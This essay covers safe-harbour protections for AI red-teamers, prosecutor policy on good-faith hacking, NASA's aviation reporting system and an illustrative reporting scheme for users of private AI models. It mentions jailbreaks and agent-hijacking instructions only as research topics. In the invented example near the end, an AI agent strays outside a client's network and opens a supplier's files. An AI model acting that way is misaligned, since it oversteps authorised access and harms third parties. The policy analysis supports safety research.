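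A safe harbour can cover testing a system, reporting harm or helping people who already use an unapproved tool. Protection for one of these activities usually does not extend to the others.

| Activity | Who gets protection | From what | Main conditions | What stays punishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Outside researchers | Lawsuits and account bans | Avoid harm and tell the owner about flaws | Extortion, stealing data |
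| Reporting | People who report an incident, including their own mistake | Fines or loss of a licence | Report quickly and honestly | Crimes and deliberate violations |
| Helping | Professionals who advise users of an unapproved tool | Discipline or liability for helping at all | Explain the risks and keep records | Negligent advice |

The consensus statement on home-built insulin systems gave clinicians something close to legal protection for helping people who use them, although a professional statement can't bind a court. A similar statement for AI might protect a hospital's IT contractor who finds staff running a private model and makes it safer. Without that protection, the safest course for the contractor is to tell staff to delete the model, and staff who expect that advice won't ask for help.

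### The proposal for AI researchers

The main safe-harbour proposal for AI covers testing, including red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that AI companies were discouraging outside safety research. Companies' terms of service forbade users to get round a model's safeguards, but researchers have to try this to find out whether the safeguards work.

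The researchers knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. They described one example, that of the artist Reid Southen, who is also one of the paper's authors.

Longpre and colleagues also describe a form of substitution. Much of the testing they knew of used Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run on their own machines without risking their accounts. This diversion is mostly harmless in itself, but it leaves fewer people looking for flaws in the hosted models that millions of people use. Many researchers also tested OpenAI's models, partly because the company often enforced its rules loosely. These observations come from informal conversations among Longpre and colleagues and other researchers they worked with, and they acknowledge missing people who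 had been too worried to start testing.

The proposed safe harbour has a legal part and a technical part. In the legal part, a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its rules for disclosing flaws. It treats their tests as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the tests. Researchers have to stay within the systems the company lists, leave other people's data alone and keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A company can't waive criminal law, so a researcher who generates illegal images as a test could still face prosecution.

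The technical part protects researchers' accounts. It probably matters more in practice, because a company can ban someone without going to court. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. A university or nonprofit could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, which the company could trace to that organisation's access keys. Alternatively, the company could let suspended researchers appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and restore the accounts of those who acted in good faith.

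The number of bans makes appeals important. Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). Very few are likely to have belonged to researchers, but one in 10,000 would still be 1,140 accounts.

Longpre and colleagues also object to companies being the sole judges of whether a researcher acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were at the time. A company embarrassed by a finding has a motive to decide that the researcher acted in bad faith.

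### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic safety research after reading an early draft of the proposal, though the researchers thought its scope was still unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter calling for such protections, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that, almost a year later, no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

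HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes where companies invite outsiders to report flaws, often for money, has most clearly adopted the legal part. In January 2026 it published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports researchers if someone else pursues a claim over authorised work. According to HackerOne's guidance, the company can't decide alone that a researcher acted in bad faith or withdraw protection afterwards. But companies have to opt in, whereas HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for ordinary software by default in new programmes. The announcement doesn't mention account suspensions.

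Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but in the bug-bounty policy it publishes there, it still reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide whether researchers acted in good faith. It says it will generally presume good faith if they follow the policy. The programme doesn't cover jailbreaks (ways to get round a model's safeguards), which Anthropic asks people to report by email.

OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems such as hidden instructions that hijack a user's AI agent. It excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns. OpenAI says researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement to join its biology campaign. These programmes are useful, but bounties pay for flaws a company wants to hear about, and a safe harbour must also protect people who find something the company would rather keep quiet.

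The European Union has gone further on retaliation. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or Z.ai. In the code's safety and security chapter, companies promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

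This covers both parts of the 2024 proposal, but apparently only for evaluators the company has selected. A researcher who buys an ordinary subscription and finds a serious flaw may get no protection from it.

American proposals are less advanced. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supports a safe harbour for outside researchers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out conditions for a law that would protect them from both lawsuits and account bans. It also points out that companies could post testing permissions and a no-retaliation promise on their websites now, without waiting for a law.

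### Prosecutors and good-faith hackers

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors that they should not charge good-faith security researchers under the anti-hacking law. To qualify under its *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, researchers must access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harm, and use the findings mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer. People who look for flaws to extort the owner don't qualify.

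According to the Department of Justice, prosecutors must consult its computer-crime specialists before they bring charges. If they want to proceed against the specialists' advice, they must tell the deputy attorney general.

The department also won't prosecute someone just for breaking the terms of service of a website that anyone can join. This should help people who test chatbots, since breaking those terms is often all they have done wrong. But an AI company can remove some of this protection by clearly withdrawing permission in writing, because the department treats any later access as unauthorised.

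Researchers can't rely on the policy in court because it creates no enforceable right. It also doesn't affect civil lawsuits, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The policy's definition covers security flaws, so someone who tests whether a chatbot gives racist advice may fall outside it.

The policy's effect is hard to judge. Prosecutors rarely announce the cases they decline, and Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said the department had "never been interested" in prosecuting good-faith research. The policy matters even less for people who test an open-weight model on their own computer, because they don't need anyone else's permission to use that computer.

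### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation has a stronger scheme, which protects people who report their own errors. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

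The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year, but soon concluded that people would report more freely to someone other than their regulator. Since April 1976 the reports have gone to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System with FAA money but has no role in punishing pilots.

Each report form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter if anything is unclear. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. The analysts also remove identifying details and destroy the original report, as NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains.

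The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives people who file reports two protections. The FAA can't use a report as evidence against them, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns about the violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their certificate. This waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot had no other recorded violation in the previous five years, and the pilot can use the stamped strip to prove that they reported within ten days.

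The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or cases that reveal a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name.

The system received about 400 reports a month at the start and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X so that crews wouldn't mistake a closed area for one in use. NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity.

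The system's effect on safety is less certain. NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented. The increase in reports can't all be due to the waiver, since electronic forms have made reporting easier and aviation has changed greatly since 1976.

Pilots are still much better protected than security researchers, who depend on a prosecutor later agreeing with them about what counts as good faith. A pilot knows in advance which penalties the FAA will waive and keeps proof of having reported.

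### A safe harbour for users of unmonitored AI tools

Neither scheme does much for someone who runs an open-weight model because an AI company refused them. The following illustrative design borrows from both and uses an invented firm.

A three-person security firm can't get into the top vetting tiers, so it runs GLM-5.3 on its own servers to test its clients' networks. One night its AI agent strays outside a client's network and opens files that belong to a supplier. The firm would qualify for protection if it had met these conditions:

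- it used the model only for lawful work, with permission from the owners of the systems it meant to test
- it kept full logs in its own storage and regularly sent digital fingerprints of them to an independent body
- it stopped the agent when it noticed the problem, and reported the incident to that body within ten days

In return, AI companies would agree not to hold the report, or the use of a private model, against the firm when it applied to a vetted programme, and would decide on its application by a fixed date. Regulators couldn't use the report as evidence or fine the firm for an honest mistake. The supplier could still sue for its losses, and prosecutors could still act if the firm had broken in deliberately. The independent body would remove the firm's name and warn other users that agents can stray in this way.

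Someone would have to set up that body. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes existing efforts to catalogue AI flaws and incidents as "fragmented". For example, the AI Incident Database collects reports of harms that are already public, while another database takes cases from users.

The scheme would have to attract people mainly by offering a route into a vetted programme, because it has few penalties to waive. Pilots can lose the certificate they need to work, but running a downloaded model is generally legal in the United States and doesn't require a licence.

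### Risky use, false claims and silence

A safe harbour might make risky use look respectable. The firm might tell clients that its private model was "covered", or take less care because it expected forgiveness. The independent body could ban such advertising and, as in aviation, refuse a waiver to anyone with a recent violation. It could also state that it protects honest reporting but hasn't approved the tool. Some firms might still take more risks, but probably not many, since users of private models already face few penalties for honest mistakes.

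Attackers could also pretend to be researchers, much as the state-sponsored group that misused Claude in 2025 did. Under a legal safe harbour, this lie would help them only after they were caught, when investigators could ask for the logs. They would then struggle to invent an innocent history because the independent body would already hold the fingerprints. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly proposes that researchers show they met the conditions, with any dispute decided after the fact.

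Protection from account bans is easier to abuse, because an attacker benefits just from keeping the account open. A report should therefore trigger the vetted programme's normal checks, not replace them. A patient attacker could still build up months of harmless logs to disguise their intent, but that takes effort they could avoid by using a private model.

The hardest problem is that people may not report at all. A pilot has a good reason to report a mistake, since a controller may have noticed it. If a pilot faces a $5,000 penalty and thinks there is a 30% chance that the FAA will find out, waiving the penalty is worth $1,500 on average. For the user of a private model who faces the same penalty but only a 1% chance of discovery, the waiver is worth $50. Even a small risk that the report will leak or lead to a lawsuit could outweigh that.

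Some of this risk is avoidable. An independent body could return reporters' details to them, as NASA does, and share a researcher's identity with third parties only with written permission, as GitHub does. Congress could also stop courts from using the reports in civil cases.

But the logs create a problem that aviation doesn't have. NASA destroys the original reports, whereas the firm has to keep its records to show that it acted in good faith, and the supplier's lawyers could ask a court for those records. If the firm deleted them after a month, it would have less to fear from a lawsuit, but a false claim to be doing research would be harder to disprove.

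Serious incidents are the hardest to cover. If the scheme followed aviation's rule and excluded accidents and crimes from protection, people who reported them would lose their anonymity in the cases where others most need a warning. But victims might never learn who had harmed them if the scheme protected anonymity in those cases too. Starting with near misses would be sensible, since a shared report of one might have saved Flight 514.

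Even then, most reports would probably come from people who wanted to join a vetted programme, such as defenders whom a hosted model had refused. Someone happy with GLM-5.3 would have little to gain from reporting.
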